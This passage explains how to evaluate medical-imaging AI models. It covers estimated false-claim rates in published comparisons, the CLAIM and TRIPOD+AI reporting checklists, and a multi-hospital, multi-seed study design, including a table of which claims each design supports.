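| | Classification | Segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with enough data for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
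| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

These figures mean that the published evidence is too weak to support the claims, not that 86% of the classification claims are false. Under this method, the probability that a claim is false cannot exceed 50%, because the top-ranked model is always more likely than not to be at least slightly better.

The estimates are based on a third of the classification papers and a figure from another source for how often the methods agree, although the conclusions held when the researchers tried lower and higher figures. They cover accuracy across medical imaging, so the percentages may differ for chest X-rays and AUROC. They also account only for the sampling of test images, so a paper could pass this check even if its result depended on a lucky random seed or on data from one hospital.

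### What the reporting guidelines ask of authors

Two checklists from 2024 cover this kind of study. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated one of them, a list of 44 items, in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, with a panel of physicians, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. Under item 33, authors should describe the external data they tested on and explain any differences in annotation between those data and the training data. Authors who did no external test should note and justify this limitation. Other items cover confidence intervals, significance tests for comparing metrics, results on every dataset, and the model's sensitivity to "initial conditions", which could include the random seed.

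The second checklist covers prediction models throughout medicine. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask authors to identify how the evaluation data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility criteria and outcome, and to report performance with confidence intervals. Authors should also describe whether and how they measured variation in performance between clusters such as hospitals or countries, but they need to report the results only "if examined". For studies with several hospitals, Collins and colleagues refer authors to a separate checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster.

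Neither checklist requires external testing. A study that tests only on held-out images from one hospital can comply with both by acknowledging that limitation, and still make a general claim in its title. Collins and colleagues state that their recommendations cover how to report a study, not how to run one. Neither checklist has an item on whether models keep the same ranking across hospitals.

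### A design that could support a general claim

A study that wants to say which of several designs is more robust could proceed as follows.

1. Before testing, write down what "more robust" means. It could be the higher mean AUROC at hospitals that supplied no training images, or the smaller performance gap, with both scores shown. Fix the tie margin, the metric and the rule for choosing among trained networks at the same time.
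2. Match the label lists once, with a radiologist, and use the same list for every model and dataset. Publish the matching table and say whether each dataset's labels come from reports or images. Abnormalities outside the list need a rule too. In Dong and colleagues' training data, a patient whose only abnormality was outside the 30 findings has a zero for every label, which does not mean that the X-ray was normal.
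3. Train every design on every source dataset with several seeds, and test every network on every dataset. Three designs, four datasets and five seeds make 60 networks and 240 sets of scores, of which 180 are external. They still come from four hospitals, and the intervals for new hospitals should use that number.
4. Publish every cell of the table by finding, with the number of positive cases and the paired interval for each difference. Releasing the models' predictions for each image would let others run comparisons that the original researchers did not think of.
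5. Describe how the datasets differ. All the teams that Dong and colleagues tested on unseen findings scored higher on the external NIH images than on PadChest, but scoliosis, a curved spine, made up 80% of the PadChest cases and 35% of the NIH ones. Without those figures, the result might pass for proof that the models transfer well.

Nobody outside a large company can retrain a big foundation model five times. Researchers can still test the released version at many hospitals, but then they are comparing finished models and cannot say much about the designs. The wording of the claim should follow from what they varied:

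| What the researchers tested | What they can claim if A wins clearly |
| --- | --- |
| One network of each design, one hospital | This network A beats this network B for patients like these |
| Several seeds, one hospital | Design A, trained this way, beats design B at this hospital |
| Several seeds, one source dataset, several target hospitals | Design A beats design B on average at hospitals like these, when trained on this source |
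| Several seeds, several source datasets and target hospitals | Design A beats design B on average across these sources and hospitals, with a prediction interval for a new one |

In the five-hospital example, A scored 0.02 higher on average and led at three of the five hospitals, but its lead at a sixth could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.11, so A did not clearly win.
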